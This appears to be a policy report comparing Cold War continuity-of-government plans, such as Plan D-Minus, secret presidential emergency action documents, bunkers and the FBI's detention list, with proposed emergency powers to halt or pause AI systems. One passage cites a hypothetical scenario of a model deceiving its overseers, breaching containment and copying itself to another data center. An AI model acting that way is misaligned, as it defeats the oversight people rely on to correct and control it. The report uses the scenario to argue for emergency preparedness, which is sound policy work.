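# Continuity-of-government planning as a precedent for emergency powers over AI

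## What is continuity-of-government planning, and what would emergency powers over AI be?

Continuity-of-government planning aims to preserve a government's leaders, authority and essential functions through a catastrophe. The United States built most of its arrangements during the Cold War, when officials thought a Soviet nuclear attack could destroy Washington within hours. They built shelters, picked relocation sites, settled lines of succession and drafted orders for a president to sign once an attack had begun. Some people who study artificial intelligence now want governments to prepare similarly for an AI catastrophe, and some of them want legal powers kept ready to shut down a dangerous system or stop the building of new ones. The Cold War plans are an obvious place to learn what happens to such powers when they go unused for decades.

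The official definition of continuity-of-government planning is fairly narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *National Continuity Policy* (2007) takes it from a directive that President George W. Bush issued that year, which describes an effort within the executive branch to keep "national essential functions" going during a catastrophic emergency, meaning any incident with extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption. Continuity of operations is the more modest task of keeping each agency's own work going, whether through a local storm or a war. Relyea (2005), in *Continuity of Government*, used a wider phrase, the "continued functioning of constitutional government under all circumstances", which includes Congress and the courts. The difference matters because a plan can keep a president's orders flowing without involving the other branches. Bush's directive left Congress and the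 courts to make their own continuity programs.

### Why nuclear weapons seemed to require planning ahead

Relyea traces Americans' concern about losing their leaders to Abraham Lincoln's assassination in 1865. But an assassin usually kills one person, and a line of succession is enough for that. The Soviet atomic explosion that became public in September 1949, and the long-range bombers and missiles that followed, meant that a single attack might kill the president, the successors and most of Congress.

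*Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* (1959), from the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization in the president's executive staff, assumes a surprise attack that kills or fatally injures 48 million people and leaves another 12 million with injuries they can survive. The country might have between a few minutes' and three hours' warning before bombers reached the border or the coasts. It might have no warning of missiles, and would have none of weapons that enemy agents had already hidden in the country. Washington is too badly damaged for any government business, many of the highest officials are casualties, and a relocated presidential office is trying to run the country over broken communications.

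Passing laws afterwards looked far too slow, if it was possible at all. Relyea cites the political scientist Norman Ornstein, who pointed out after the attacks of September 11, 2001 that a literal reading of the Constitution cast doubt on whether a Congress that had lost most of its members could convene. Both houses had long counted a quorum from members who were "chosen, sworn and living", so deaths would not prevent a quorum, but having too many surviving members in hospital still could. Plan D-Minus did provide for recalling Congress as soon as possible, and its drafts included a resolution for legislators to ratify what the president had already done.

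Dwight Eisenhower's administration tried to make emergency decisions in advance. In 1956 the director of the Office of Defense Mobilization asked agencies to begin drafting emergency orders, the predecessors of today's presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) (Burr, 2025, *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*). Between 1956 and 1960 Eisenhower also approved secret instructions that let military commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack killed both the president and the vice president.

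If nobody will have time to decide after an attack, someone should decide before it, but that doesn't mean the executive should decide alone. Charles Fairman, a law professor, made this point to a congressional subcommittee in 1956. During a civil defense exercise the previous June, Eisenhower had proclaimed mock martial law. Fairman thought officials had probably drafted the declaration in a hurry after realizing that existing legislation did not give the president enough authority. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Fairman Asks for Wartime Law Plan*, he wanted any military government after an attack to rest on laws that Congress had already enacted. A statute debated in peacetime saves as much time in a crisis as a secret draft order.

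### Plans, standby powers, declarations and inherent powers

A plan has no legal force by itself. D-Minus directed agencies to assume, for planning purposes, that the president would take the actions on its list, but it also stated that in a real attack the president would still decide whether to take any of them. A PEAD is closer to law because it needs only a signature, but it has no legal force until it is signed.

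A standby power is one already written into law that lies unused until a stated trigger activates it. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) gives an example from the Communications Act. During the Second World War, Congress let the president close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Congress was thinking of telephones and telegrams. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits on emergency powers, worries that a president could now interpret the same words as covering the internet.

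Emergency powers usually become available when the president formally declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, as happened after the September 11 attacks. The declaration unlocks only specific powers that Congress has placed in other statutes. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts 137 such provisions. In 1973, a Senate committee counted 470 emergency provisions of various kinds. A few emergency laws need no declaration, including the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send federal troops to put down civil unrest.

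An inherent power is one that a president claims directly from the Constitution, without authorization from a statute. Lincoln claimed such power when he blockaded Southern ports and spent money without authorization from Congress. Goitein notes that the Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers and that the Supreme Court has offered little guidance on implied ones. The Court has sometimes rejected claims to such powers, as in 1952, when it stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

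All four appear in D-Minus, which is a good reason to distinguish them. The plan called for the president to proclaim an unlimited national emergency, at which point standby legislation would take effect. The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization cited the president's "extraordinary powers" under the Constitution as the legal authority for planned actions that no statute covered, if waiting for one would endanger the country. This last step was important because it let the planners write down any measure they thought necessary and leave the question of who had authorized it until later.

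### What emergency powers over AI would cover

An AI model is a program whose abilities come mostly from training, a very large computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Training and running these models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips housed in data centers. The computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025).

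AI needs chips and data centers, which are physical things that governments can regulate. Compute controls are legal limits on access to them, such as a rule that a company must have a license to buy a certain chip.

A halt order is a government order to stop running, or giving access to, a particular existing AI system that somebody thinks is dangerous. The leading example is the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 to cut access. A pause is easy to confuse with a halt order but reaches much further. It stops the development of a whole class of systems, including ones nobody has built yet, for a fixed time or until conditions are met, and it binds companies that may have done nothing wrong.

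The main reason to want such authority quickly is loss of control, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company has a new model that speeds up its AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and to find holes in the software that contains it. The company isn't sure its safeguards are good enough, but it expects a less careful competitor to overtake it if it waits, so it gives the model a large share of its research. Progress then accelerates until nobody can steer it. By then the model may be able to copy itself to a distant data center, so switching off the original would no longer solve the problem.

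This is the nuclear planners' argument about time, with the threat coming from a research lab instead of a bomber fleet. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) likewise warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Chatham House adds a political reason to prepare, arguing that governments in a crisis rarely create new mechanisms and instead use existing ones, so whatever was prepared beforehand tends to become the policy.

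A government can prepare for an emergency without gaining new powers. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline, auditors inside the companies, an emergency unit, drills, and written plans with "red lines" that would trigger them. Nearly all of this is planning in the strict sense. Someone could accept every item and still oppose a standby power to halt or pause anything.

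Rozenshtein, a law professor, gives reasons for caution in a lecture that imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack the power grid or the banks. Within hours the president invokes emergency statutes and inherent authority, and AI systems begin monitoring all network traffic. The crisis ends in perhaps 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. This scenario is a forecast, and it involves an attack by people using AI rather than a loss of control over AI. But it rests on a long series of cases in which courts deferred to presidents during emergencies. Rozenshtein argues that those powers were limited mostly because the emergencies ended, and a threat from AI might never clearly end.

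Little published work connects the two subjects. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) comes closest. It studies how Cold War continuity provisions in 35 state constitutions might apply in an AI emergency, and focuses on what state legislatures could do to restore order. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the federal plans with compute controls, halt orders or pauses, so this report's comparison is a first attempt.

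### Five questions for any emergency power

An emergency power can be described by what triggers it, who decides that the trigger has occurred, how far the power reaches, when it ends, and who reviews its use. A law can define some of these carefully and omit others, and problems usually start with the omissions.

Frazier's *States need to define emergency* quotes the template that 35 states adapted for their continuity-of-government provisions. The powers apply in an emergency "resulting from disasters caused by enemy attack". Voters who approved the provisions were thinking of nuclear war, and it is unclear whether a cyberattack or an attack by a terrorist group would count. The template doesn't specify who decides. A few states have since named the governor, and in the others it is probably the legislature. The template allows whatever measures are "necessary and proper" for keeping government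 running, which is close to no limit, and the quoted text has no end date. Legislatures have rarely invoked the provisions, and when they did, the courts generally deferred to them.

A clear legal limit can still need someone to defend it. The law that lets a president take control of Washington's police force limits that control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. As that deadline approached in 2025, Donald Trump said that without an extension, he could keep control by declaring a national emergency. According to Goitein, none of the 137 powers that such a declaration unlocks has anything to do with that police force.

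For AI, the trigger looks like the hardest of the five. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Whoever decides would have wide discretion, which makes review more pressing. Courts do not always defer. In February 2026, Lawfare recounts, the Supreme Court threw out Trump's use of emergency authority to impose global tariffs. But those tariffs had been in force for months by then, and a halt order could have most of its effect in days.

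### Three outcomes that need separating

Secret plans, secret abuses and emergencies that never end are different outcomes, and evidence of one is weak evidence of another, so the history of emergency planning should not be told as a single story about all three.

Some emergency plans have never been used. The executive branch has revised its presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) for decades and had 56 of them in 2017. The Brennan Center reports that none has ever been "leaked, declassified, or deployed", which would mean that no one has been detained under them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the documents are secret and, as the Brennan Center also notes, no law requires the executive to show them to Congress. Abramsky (2026) relays two Washington insiders' warnings about them in *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy*.

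Officials acted on other plans in secret. Eisenhower's instructions gave military commanders authority in peacetime to use nuclear weapons. No commander ever used that authority, and the first documentary proof of it came out in 1998. The FBI also kept a list of people to arrest in a war, and continued to keep it when there was no war to justify it.

Other emergency powers were lawful and public but never ended. Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in March 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law from the First World War. Congress's 2001 authorization of military force was still in effect more than two decades later, and Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still running. Greater openness would not have fixed this, since anyone could look the powers up. The laws lacked a date on which they would lapse unless Congress voted for them again.

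## What did the Cold War plans provide, and for whom?

Anyone can now read the April 1959 edition of Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus, the government's plan for the aftermath of a surprise nuclear attack. It summarizes in one line each order that officials expected the president to sign. The orders were separate documents, and their texts are still secret. The summaries make the planners' aims fairly clear, but they don't show how far the orders would have gone.

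### The country that the planners expected

The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization attributed 29 million of the plan's 48 million deaths to blast and heat and 19 million to fallout. It expected about 120 million people to survive uninjured. The country would have roughly 100,000 usable hospital beds, down from 1.6 million, and medical supplies would run short within seven to ten days. Plenty of grain and livestock would survive, but many of the warehouses and rail lines for distributing them would not. In the damaged areas, money would become useless, and people would barter and loot.

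Much of the plan follows from this picture, because if food exists but can't reach people, somebody has to ration it and find trucks. The planners wanted immediate ceilings on prices, wages and rents, federal control of production and fuel, limits on where people could travel, and compulsory lodging for refugees. Welfare would go to everyone in need, but medical care would follow "the national rather than the individual needs". The program was harsh, but a country that had just lost more than a quarter of its people would probably need most of it.

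Other measures dealt mainly with security rather than shortages. One proclamation authorized the arrest of "persons considered dangerous to national security". Others controlled enemy aliens and let the secretary of defense set up military areas and exclude anyone from them. A new Office of Censorship would inspect communications crossing the country's borders, while the news media would follow a voluntary code. The planners assumed that Soviet agents would be committing sabotage, which explains these orders, but the summaries give no criteria for deciding who was dangerous. *Federal Emergency Plan D / Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs)*, published by The Black Vault, a website that archives released government records, connects the arrests to the Security Index, a list the FBI already kept.

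All of these belonged to the most urgent group of orders, which the planners called H-hour actions. The president was to consider them after an attack, or after receiving intelligence that one had begun, even if nothing in the United States had yet been damaged. A report of incoming missiles was enough, and such reports can be wrong. People who want a halt order for AI to be issued in response to warning signs, before any visible harm, would have to accept a similar risk of acting on a false alarm.

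The planners intended to ask Congress for legislation, but by then people might already have been in detention for some time. A draft resolution about the arrests was among the "reserve" actions, which the president would consider once conditions seemed to demand them. These actions also included the War Resources Act, a bill to let the government seize factories, control employment, settle labor disputes and censor communications.

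The plans limited some powers more carefully than others. The military could enforce ordinary law only if another proclamation proved inadequate. But the director of the mobilization office could take over a state government's essential functions after deciding that it was "unable or unwilling" to perform them, and the summary includes no test for unwillingness. Hardly any of the summaries include an end point for the powers. An exception is the order that kept soldiers in service until six months after the war or the emergency, whichever ended later. The full orders may have had better limits, but nobody outside the government can check.

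The NSC Planning Board (1957), which advised the National Security Council, reviewed an earlier edition of the plan and concluded that the planned presidential actions "appear unreal" given the assumed attack. The planners had worked out the recovery in detail but had planned much less for how the country would get through the chaos of the first days. The board wanted more attention to law and order and more reliance on state and local governments. The 1959 edition relies primarily on those governments but also includes orders to create at least nine new federal emergency agencies.

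Eisenhower had similar doubts. When a cabinet secretary remarked that 450 people had evacuated "rather smoothly" in a 1956 exercise, he replied that people would be hysterical in a real attack, and later he asked who was going to bury the dead. But he accepted that the government would have to take control. He had told advisers in 1955, "We would have to run this country as one big camp", according to Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*, which is based partly on accounts from planners who began to talk after the Cold War.

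### How an order became ready to sign

A presidential emergency action document (PEAD) began as a one-line proposal from a government department. If the mobilization office's planners approved it, the department drafted the full order and a statement explaining why the president might need it, which statutes it relied on, and where it departed from government practice in earlier wars. The Bureau of the Budget asked other agencies for comments, the Justice Department checked the order's form and legality, and the draft then went to the White House.

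A president who approved a D-Minus order, for planning only, put it in an emergency file that aides kept within reach at all times. Time reports that Eisenhower had already initialed the orders in his White House vault, including some that would have imposed martial law. The initials were probably this planning approval, not the signature that would put an order into force.

The planners then had to get the president's orders to agencies whose offices might no longer exist. Each order had a code word. An agency kept numbered copies of its orders in one safe and a sealed envelope listing the code words in another. After an attack, a short message would give the code words of the orders the president had signed. An official would open the envelope, match each word to an order, and start carrying out those orders "without further direction".

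A presidential emergency action document (PEAD) would become unclassified once the president signed it. Until then, agencies could not copy it. They could use its wording in their own directives for training and planning, but only if they presented the words as their own and did not mention the president's document. A government employee could therefore be preparing to carry out a PEAD without knowing that it existed.

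Each year, around the anniversary of an order's approval, the agency that had drafted it was asked to review it and had 20 days to reply. On paper, this was careful work, surely more so than anything officials could have managed during an attack, but everyone who checked a draft worked for the president.

### What outsiders know about PEADs

No PEAD is known to have been declassified or leaked, so everything outsiders know about the contents of PEADs comes from other papers that mention them. Those papers are much better sources on the Cold War than on the present.

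According to the Brennan Center, official reports from the 1960s indicate that various PEADs let the president suspend habeas corpus, detain "dangerous persons", censor the news media and prevent international travel. Suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court decide whether a detention is lawful, would have removed the main way to challenge an arrest under the detention order. The 1959 summaries also include the arrests, censorship, and controls on people entering or leaving the country, but the evidence on habeas corpus comes from the later reports.

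The Brennan Center also lists PEADs that imposed forms of martial law, issued a general warrant to search and seize people and property, and stopped production of the Federal Register, the daily record of the government's rules and orders. Stopping the Register was probably less drastic than it sounds, because Plan D-Minus had an order for another way of publishing official documents. Time also interviewed the Register's director, Martha Girard, whose job after an attack was to publish an emergency edition from a bunker. Survivors were supposed to be able to find out which crisis rules applied to them. It is harder to find a benign explanation for the general warrant, which would let officials search people without giving a court a particular reason.

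Few public records cover the presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) between the end of the 1960s and George W. Bush's presidency. In 2004 senior members of Bush's staff began a full review, which one official called an "urgent and compelling security effort". Further reviews followed in 2006 and 2008. The Brennan Center requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and Bush's presidential library released more than 500 pages. It withheld about 6,000 others in full because they were classified, along with almost everything of substance about the PEADs.

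The evidence is best on control of communications. Officials examined at least one PEAD for using the president's wartime power under the Communications Act, and the records suggest that they added three more. A National Security Council staff member noted that the law was "very broad", which shows that officials saw how far it might reach, but not that any of these orders would shut down the internet.

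The evidence on detention takes more interpretation. According to a June 2008 memo, the Justice Department was still revising one document "in light of recent Supreme Court opinion". The Brennan Center concludes that the opinion must be *Boumediene v. Bush*, which held that Guantanamo Bay prisoners had a constitutional right to challenge their detention. If so, an order on habeas corpus had probably survived from the early Cold War. The inference is good, but it depends on matching the memo's date to a case. Nobody outside the government knows how the revision came out, and the lawyers may have narrowed the order to comply with the ruling.

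The reviewers highlighted a 1978 law that allows limits on passport use because of war or danger to travelers. Presidents have used it to ban travel to particular countries, such as North Korea, and a draft order might do no more than that. William Arkin, a journalist who has studied PEADs for years, noticed that the released papers deal almost entirely with civilian agencies. He suggested that discussion of the military's role is classified at a higher level, which is plausible but inferred from what is missing.

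The review added eight PEADs, and there is no sign that officials canceled any. In December 2008, a month before Bush left office, the Justice Department sent the White House a finished set. In the covering letter, which is in the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Continuity Emergency Documents* (2017), department lawyers wrote that they had updated the orders for changes in the law and in "the exercise of executive power", and that they approved them "as to form and general legality". They expected to review an order again if a president wanted to issue it, and they could then object to that particular use even though they had found the order lawful in general. But this second review would take place during the emergency, when the pressure to agree would be greatest.

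The same file has a distribution list of emergency officials at dozens of agencies, including one from the Tennessee Valley Authority's police. Some agencies were to get only background information. The list includes no congressional office, and the Brennan Center found no evidence that the administration consulted Congress. The contents of today's PEADs are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them deals with AI.

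### Who had a place in the shelters

The orders were useful only if somebody survived to sign them and carry them out. The main refuge for civilian leaders was Mount Weather, a bunker the government completed in 1958 inside a Virginia mountain 48 miles by air from Washington. The Pentagon's counterpart was Raven Rock, or Site R, near Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* describes it as a communications center and alternate command post that the military stopped staffing around the clock in February 1992.

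People got places at Mount Weather because of the office they held. Time's *Civil Defense Doomsday Hideaway* reports that the evacuation list covered several hundred people, including cabinet secretaries and the heads or deputies of key departments and agencies. Most carried special identification cards. William Brock, Ronald Reagan's labor secretary and 11th in line for the presidency, said he never went anywhere without his. Supreme Court justices also had places. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes cots for 2,000 people, but only the president, the cabinet and the justices had private rooms.

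Most government workers had no place at any relocation site. A draft order in Plan D-Minus told employees in Washington who had no relocation assignment to leave the area when the sirens sounded and follow local officials' instructions to the public. Places went to people whose work the government needed. That rule is defensible, but it also meant that the system's planners could expect to be among those it protected.

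Congress had its own shelter under the Greenbrier, a luxury resort in West Virginia. HistoryNet recounts that Eisenhower urged the four party leaders in the House and Senate to plan a refuge, arguing that the Constitution requires a working legislature as well as a president. Accounts differ on whether those leaders or the Defense Department picked the site. Builders finished the shelter in October 1962, just before the Cuban missile crisis. They disguised part of it as the hotel's exhibition hall, where conventions met for decades.

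The Greenbrier resort's Cold War bunker had a bed for every member of Congress, but almost none of them knew about it. NPR's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011) quotes the hotel's historian, Bob Conte, who said that each of the 1,100 beds "was assigned to somebody" throughout the shelter's 30 years. Staff revised their plans whenever the membership changed. But according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018), only the congressional leadership was ever briefed. The resort was five hours from Washington by road, or an hour by air, so getting all 535 members there would have been difficult even if they had known about the shelter.

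The plans mostly excluded officials' families. Officials could not bring relatives to Mount Weather, and J. Leo Bourassa, who once ran the site, told Time that he would have had guards shoot anyone not on the roster who tried to get in, including officials' relatives. Tip O'Neill, a former speaker of the House, recalled losing interest in the Greenbrier "when they told me my wife would not be going with me". The Greenbrier's former superintendent, Paul Fritz Bugas, remembered plans to expand the site for families, but it is unclear whether anyone carried them out. By contrast, Standard Oil of New Jersey's shelter in upstate New York had more than 50 bedrooms for key company officials and their families.

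The rule excluding families may have weakened the whole plan. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official during the missile crisis, thought it unrealistic that people would "run for the hills" and leave their families behind, and many other former officials agreed. One piece of evidence against them comes from the great blackout of November 1965, when Bourassa feared that a nuclear strike had caused the power failure and ordered Mount Weather's staff to report. More than 80 percent came, although the site would not have sheltered their families. But they were the bunker's own employees, and nobody had told them that a war had started, so a cabinet secretary with ten minutes to say goodbye to his family might have behaved differently.

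The public got instructions for building their own shelters. Plan D-Minus assumed that in large parts of the country, people could survive only by sheltering for a considerable time. Yet Time's *The Atom Facts of Attack*, from Eisenhower's presidency, reports that the government was distributing 50 million booklets on how to build a shelter at home for $175. Walter Strope, a Navy radiation expert, thought that federal shelters costing $5 billion to $20 billion could save a high percentage of the population, but Congress was unwilling to pay. A 1989 brochure suggested building a makeshift fallout shelter from furniture and books, and by 1991 the government was spending less than 50 cents per person a year on civil defense.

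Sheltering a few hundred officials is far cheaper than sheltering everyone, and survivors would have been worse off with no government. The planners had considered what the public would need after an attack, including rations, medical care and housing, but they had done much less to help people survive it.

### What the secrecy protected, and from whom

The case for secrecy was strongest for the Greenbrier shelter. It could protect its occupants from fallout and a distant explosion but not from a direct hit, so it was safe only while the Soviet Union didn't know where it was. Newspapers ended its usefulness by revealing it in May 1992, and congressional leaders of both parties made this argument for secrecy in a joint statement condemning the articles.

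But secrecy also shielded the shelter from scrutiny. Editors told the Los Angeles Times that House Speaker Thomas Foley had asked them not to publish, both for national security and because he feared that a costly secret bunker would make a scandal-plagued House look bad. The Washington Times believed that Foley also feared criticism from fellow members, most of whom had never heard of the shelter. Ted Gup, who wrote the Washington Post's article, argued that the shelter was already obsolete because its designers had counted on hours of warning while bombers flew over the Arctic, and missiles had cut that to minutes. Few people could have raised this objection earlier because so few members of Congress knew the shelter existed.

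During Eisenhower's presidency, the House Appropriations Committee refused an open request for $2.7 million to start an underground shelter for key government agencies. In the same period, the government was spending $14 million on the Greenbrier, a shelter for Congress. Congress might have approved the Greenbrier in an open vote, since the shelter was for its own use, but most members never had the chance to decide.

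Meanwhile, the secret was poorly kept in other places. People who lived near the Greenbrier had guessed what it was, and one resident told Smithsonian Magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* that they didn't discuss it with outsiders. Defense experts assumed that Mount Weather was on Soviet target maps. The Federal Emergency Management Agency still left the site out of its published budget, and even the agency's head of congressional affairs admitted knowing little about it. By then, the secrecy kept information from Americans more reliably than from the Soviets.

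Officials also withheld information that had nothing to do with locations. Truthout's *Briefing the President but Keeping the Public in the Dark* reports that an official estimate of deaths in a nuclear war, given to Eisenhower in 1958, stayed secret for more than 50 years. Without such numbers, voters could hardly judge whether $175 home shelters were an adequate policy. Some of the secrecy made no sense. FAS's *Furor Over Reclassification* describes a 1958 Pentagon book of emergency plans that a historian had copied at the National Archives and published. Officials later reclassified the original and removed it from the archives, while the published version remained on sale.

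Public exposure didn't always change the plans much. Theodore Koop, a CBS vice president, had agreed to serve as national censor in a war, with a staff of about 40 other civilian executives. After press reports revealed this in 1970, the government formally dissolved the censorship unit. According to Time, it then quietly gave the unit's duties to another part of the emergency organization.

A PEAD still works after a congressional committee has read it, whereas a bunker can be destroyed once an enemy learns its location. Some details may need to be kept from the public, since news of a draft order to limit bank withdrawals might start a run on the banks, and a saboteur could plan around an order to close particular networks. But that doesn't justify keeping the orders from every member of Congress, because the executive branch already has to report its most sensitive covert operations to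 at least some of them. With AI, a government might reasonably hide how it would cut off a particular data center, but it has much less reason to hide from Congress who could order that and under which law.

Senator Edward Markey and two colleagues proposed such disclosure in July 2020 in the REIGN Act, which The LegiList summarizes in *Restraint of Executive In Governing Nation Act of 2020* (2020). The president would have had to give Congress every existing PEAD within 15 days of enactment, and each new or revised one within 30 days of approval. The summary mentions no power to veto an order, but members could have objected to one, or passed a law to narrow it, before a crisis made that nearly impossible.

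The REIGN Act of 2020 died in committee (LegiScan, 2020). That September, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2020) published a broader reform bill with a section on disclosing presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) to Congress. Supporters have kept adding the idea to larger bills. One, from the Congress that began in 2025, also has a section on the president's wartime powers over communications (Congress.wiki).

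## How did a wartime detention plan become a peacetime list?

Plan D-Minus called for the arrest of dangerous people, and by 1959 the FBI had been collecting their names for twenty years. It had continued after an attorney general told it to stop and after Congress passed a law with a narrower standard. Presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) are still secret, but in the 1970s the Senate's Church Committee obtained many of the FBI's internal papers on the list. Its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) quotes them at length, so outsiders can read what officials decided and the reasons they gave each other.

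### A list for a war that had not begun

J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had kept an index like this before. After the First World War he supervised the Justice Department's investigations of radicals, and by October 1920 his division's index had 150,000 cards. Some agents thought the later lists grew out of that experience, according to *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1976), a study by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress.

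In September 1939, as war broke out in Europe, the FBI told its field offices to report on people with German, Italian or Communist "sympathies". Agents were to collect the names of subscribers to German- and Italian-language newspapers. Two months later, headquarters began listing people it thought would be dangerous if left free during a war or national emergency. It planned to arrest some of them as soon as fighting started and only watch others, whose past suggested "the possibility but not the probability" that they would act against the country. Agents who questioned people about a suspect had a cover story that they were checking the registration of foreign agents.

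By June 1940 officials were calling this the custodial detention list. Their targets included members of the pro-Nazi German American Bund and the Ku Klux Klan, but also Communist candidates for public office and people who wrote Communist books. Today in Civil Liberties History's *FBI Memo Launches Notorious Custodial Detention Index* names Roger Baldwin, the director of the American Civil Liberties Union, as one of those listed. The FBI also marked Ralph Bunche for detention in the 1940s, according to an archival note in SNAC's *United States. Federal Bureau of Investigation*. Bunche, a political scientist, later worked at the United Nations and won the Nobel Peace Prize.

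There was a good argument for having some kind of list. In 1942 the government put about 112,000 Japanese Americans and Japanese immigrants in camps solely because of their race. *Establishing a Permanent Domestic Intelligence Structure*, a chapter of the Church Committee's final report, points out that the custodial detention program was supposed to prevent such mass internment by letting officials decide case by case whom to detain. Hoover opposed the internment. After Pearl Harbor, the government used the program only against enemy aliens it considered dangerous, and it never carried out the program's plans to detain citizens.

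For a while, a Justice Department unit outside the FBI could also check the names. Attorney General Robert Jackson wanted this review, but Hoover objected that the files would leak and put informants' lives at risk. The FBI had to hand over the files after five months of negotiation.

### Biddle's order and Hoover's new name

In July 1943 Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, ordered an end to the list. Biddle wrote that no statute authorized a detention list of citizens, and that the evidence and standards behind it were poor. But he objected mainly to the idea of measuring how dangerous someone is "in the abstract", without regard to time or circumstances, which he called "impractical, unwise, and dangerous". He saw the department's job as investigating people who might have broken the law.

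Hoover kept the list and renamed it the Security Index, apparently without anyone telling Biddle. Under new instructions, agents were never to mention it in investigative reports, or to discuss it with anyone outside the FBI except certain military and naval intelligence officers. The FBI's theory, as *Establishing a Permanent Domestic Intelligence Structure* reports, was that the order covered only the ratings made by the Justice Department's own reviewers. That is hard to reconcile with Biddle's statement that there was no justification for keeping such a list.

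Biddle had also abolished the review unit that month, which made sense if the list was gone. But Hoover kept the list, and without the unit, no lawyers outside the FBI were checking the names.

In 1941, Hoover told a House committee that the wartime structure would end or shrink considerably once the emergency was over. The FBI did cut back toward the end of the war, and by April 1945 it was making new cards only for the most important Communists. The Church Committee's *Domestic Intelligence in the Cold War Era* contrasts Hoover's promise with what happened next.

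### Planning mass arrests without Congress

In February 1946 D. M. Ladd, the head of the FBI's intelligence division, proposed making a card for every member of the Communist Party. He argued that arresting only the leaders would not be enough in a war with the Soviet Union, because any member with a job in industry could do damage. The fear of Soviet spying had a basis. That June, a Canadian commission reported that government employees in Canada had passed secrets to Soviet intelligence, which had found them through Communist groups. But most of the party members covered by Ladd's proposal were not spies.

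Ladd's main difficulty was that no law allowed the mass arrest of citizens. The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, but prosecutors might struggle to prove that ordinary Communist Party members knew the party had this aim. The laws on rebellion and seditious conspiracy required an overt act. Ladd also expected mass arrests to cause an outcry from liberals, so he suggested preparing "educational material" about communism right away, so that the public would already support the FBI if an emergency came.

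Hoover told Attorney General Tom Clark about the Security Index in March 1946, without saying that it had existed since Biddle's order. He then recommended asking Congress for authority to detain people, but the Justice Department refused. An unsigned department memo from late 1947 warned that a request would start "a loud and acrimonious discussion". It argued that in an emergency the president could suspend habeas corpus and let Congress ratify the decision later, and that if Congress could not meet, the situation would be so desperate that nobody would question the president. The memo thus used the possible destruction of Congress in a future war as a reason not to consult Congress while it could still meet.

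Congress had no part in this planning. The department put its draft proclamations and orders into an "Attorney General's Portfolio". There were three copies, two of them at the FBI. In February 1949 Clark and Defense Secretary James Forrestal agreed that the attorney general would be responsible for detaining civilians and the FBI would make the arrests.

When the department asked that September how the FBI chose names, Hoover described a test with two parts. A person had to show sympathy with the main beliefs of the Communist Party, a similar group or the Nationalist Party of Puerto Rico, and also show one further sign of danger, such as a job in a vital industry or a potential for sabotage. But promoting the organization's aims counted as a further sign, so a party member could meet both parts just by being active. In July 1950 the index held 11,930 people, about 97 percent of them American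 citizens.

### The detention law that officials set aside

In September 1950, Congress passed the Emergency Detention Act as Title II of the Internal Security Act, over Harry Truman's veto. It allowed the president to declare an "internal security emergency" after an invasion, an insurrection or a declaration of war. The government could then detain anyone it had reasonable ground to believe would "probably" commit espionage or sabotage, or conspire to. Detainees would get a hearing, a review by a board and an appeal to a federal court.

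This law was severe because it allowed detention for crimes that nobody had committed yet, but it had a trigger, a test and a way to challenge mistakes. Shortly after it passed, Attorney General J. Howard McGrath told Hoover to disregard it and continue the existing program. According to an FBI memo, department officials acknowledged that the law conflicted with their plan but thought the law was "unworkable".

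An FBI official listed objections to the act in 1952. Many people on the index did not meet the act's standard. The act left habeas corpus in force, allowed no detentions when an invasion was merely threatened, and apparently did not provide for searches. It also required a warrant for each person, whereas the portfolio had one master warrant for everybody. The complaint about warrants is understandable, because issuing thousands of them in the hours after a nuclear attack might have been impossible, but the department could have asked Congress to amend the act. Most of the official's other objections were to protections that Congress had put in it.

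In 1951, some Justice Department lawyers tried to bring the criteria closer to the act. The FBI protested, and after more than a year the department gave way. Attorney General James McGranery confirmed in writing that the government would follow the portfolio. In April 1953 the next attorney general, Herbert Brownell, authorized the FBI to start the arrests and searches as soon as it learned of a major surprise attack on Washington.

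The Church Committee concluded that pervasive secrecy allowed officials to disregard the law. Congress had debated detention in public and passed a detention law over a veto, but there is no sign that anyone told its members the executive branch was using a different plan. In 1956, Charles Fairman advised a congressional subcommittee that emergency powers should rest on laws passed in advance. Such a law had already existed for detention for six years, but Congress also needed a way to find out whether officials were following it.

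### Who was on the list

After the Korean War began, the FBI added all active Communist Party members to its index, which more than doubled in about four years. The figures through 1959 come from the Church Committee and the later ones from GAO.

| Date | People listed | Index |
|---|---|---|
| July 1950 | 11,930 | Security Index |
| Early 1951 | 13,901 | Security Index |
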